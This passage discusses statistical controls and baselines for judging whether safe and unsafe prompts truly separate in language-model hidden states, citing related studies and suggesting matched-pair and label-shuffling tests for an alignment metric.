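A score for how well "safe" and "unsafe" prompts separate depends as much on the safe prompts as on the unsafe ones. Replacing the safe prompts is one of the easiest controls to run.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, paired three sets of harmful requests with three sets of harmless ones, using equal numbers from each. Two of the harmless sets served as the main comparison. The third came from JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble harmful requests in style. The paper reports that separability was lower with this third set, although the models and the harmful requests were the same.

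The researchers convert the hidden states of a middle layer into provisional predictions of the next token, then check whether the uncertainty of those predictions rises or falls steadily through the prompt. They use this trend instead of a cluster score. Harmful prompts made the uncertainty fall in Llama and Qwen models but rise in a Gemma model, so they had to set a direction for each. The average uncertainty carried little signal. The researchers say the work characterises the signal and is not a finished detector.

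Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *TERM*, using PCA maps of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. The maps showed seven families of disguised harmful requests beside four different sets of harmless prompts and XSTest, a collection of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that overcautious models tend to refuse. The families lay in different regions and partly overlapped with the harmless prompts, including those from XSTest.

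Dang and colleagues warn that the maps alone can't establish whether all the families share one direction for safety in the original space. PCA could miss such a direction.

The equivalent control for AQI would replace the exam questions with harmless requests about medicines, locks or crime. If the score fell sharply, most of the original separation would have come from topic and style. If it stayed high, the evidence that the model represents harm would be much stronger.

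### Baselines for a separation score

A separation score is easier to interpret next to a baseline score for groups that do not differ in the property of interest. The simplest baseline is a random split. Splitting the 5,000 MMLU prompts randomly in half and scoring the halves as classes should give a silhouette of about 0 and a Calinski-Harabasz index of about 1.

With many prompts, a real but tiny difference between classes can easily score better than a random split. For example, if there are 10,000 prompts and the squared distance between the class centres is only 1% of the variance within each class, the Calinski-Harabasz index is about 26, but the silhouette is only about 0.002.

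This baseline helps explain the near-zero silhouettes for associated hallucinations. A lower Davies-Bouldin index means better-separated groups. For two random groups as large as Llama's associated hallucinations and correct answers, the index would be about 63, and the reported value is 14.2. For Mistral, the random value would be about 61, and the reported value is 25.3. If the researchers computed the index on all their answers, the groups were further apart than chance would produce, which fits the probe results.

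Splitting the data by a known but irrelevant property is a more demanding test. Someone checking AQI could compare history questions with chemistry questions, or unsafe prompts from one collection with unsafe prompts from another. Safety doesn't distinguish these groups, so their scores show how much separation topic or source can produce. If safe and unsafe prompts had a silhouette score of 0.20, and history and chemistry questions had 0.18, safety wouldn't be needed to explain most of the 0.20.

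Shuffling the labels of the actual prompts tests whether a score could have arisen by chance. A researcher randomly reassigns the labels "safe" and "unsafe" while keeping the class sizes the same, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, the probability of such a result with meaningless labels is at most 1 in 1,000.

A label-shuffling test has to repeat every step that uses the labels after each shuffle, including learning the layer weights for AQI. If the weights come from the real labels and only the final score uses shuffled ones, the comparison favours the real labels. Shuffling also doesn't remove confounding. The labels in LITMUS match the prompts' sources perfectly, so the real labels would score higher than the shuffled ones even if the model represented only the source.

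Comparing the language model with an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights, helps to show what the model has learned. Different words produce different vectors even in the untrained network, so exam questions and harmful requests may separate somewhat before any training. The accuracy of a probe on the hidden states is a safer measure for this comparison than silhouette scores, which may not be comparable between the two networks. Counting the words in each prompt provides an even simpler baseline. If word counts classify the prompts as well as a probe on the model's hidden states does, the separation is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

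The right baseline for studying the effect of safety training is the same model before that training, so that any increase in AQI has a known starting point. Farzam and colleagues compared their small trained network with a randomly initialised one and found less leakage after training. That comparison isolates the effect of training the small network. Training the same network on the hidden states of an untrained language model would show how much of the separation depends on what the language model has learned.

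The most direct way to deal with confounding is to write matched pairs of prompts that share a subject, length and sentence form, and differ only in whether the request is harmful. One prompt might ask how to recover one's own account, and the other how to get into someone else's. If the pairs cover many subjects, researchers can train a probe on some subjects and test it on the others. The cluster score will usually be lower than on LITMUS, because topic now adds to the spread within each class, but any remaining separation is much easier to attribute to harm.

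With crossed prompts, one can also score the same vectors twice, labeled first by safety and then by source. In the invented example above, model X has an index of 1 for safety and 91 for source, while model Y has 23 for both. This comparison is impossible on LITMUS because all the safe prompts come from MMLU and all the unsafe ones come from elsewhere. Adding safe prompts from the collections that supplied the unsafe ones would make the two labelings differ, and the existing AQI code could then score each model on both.
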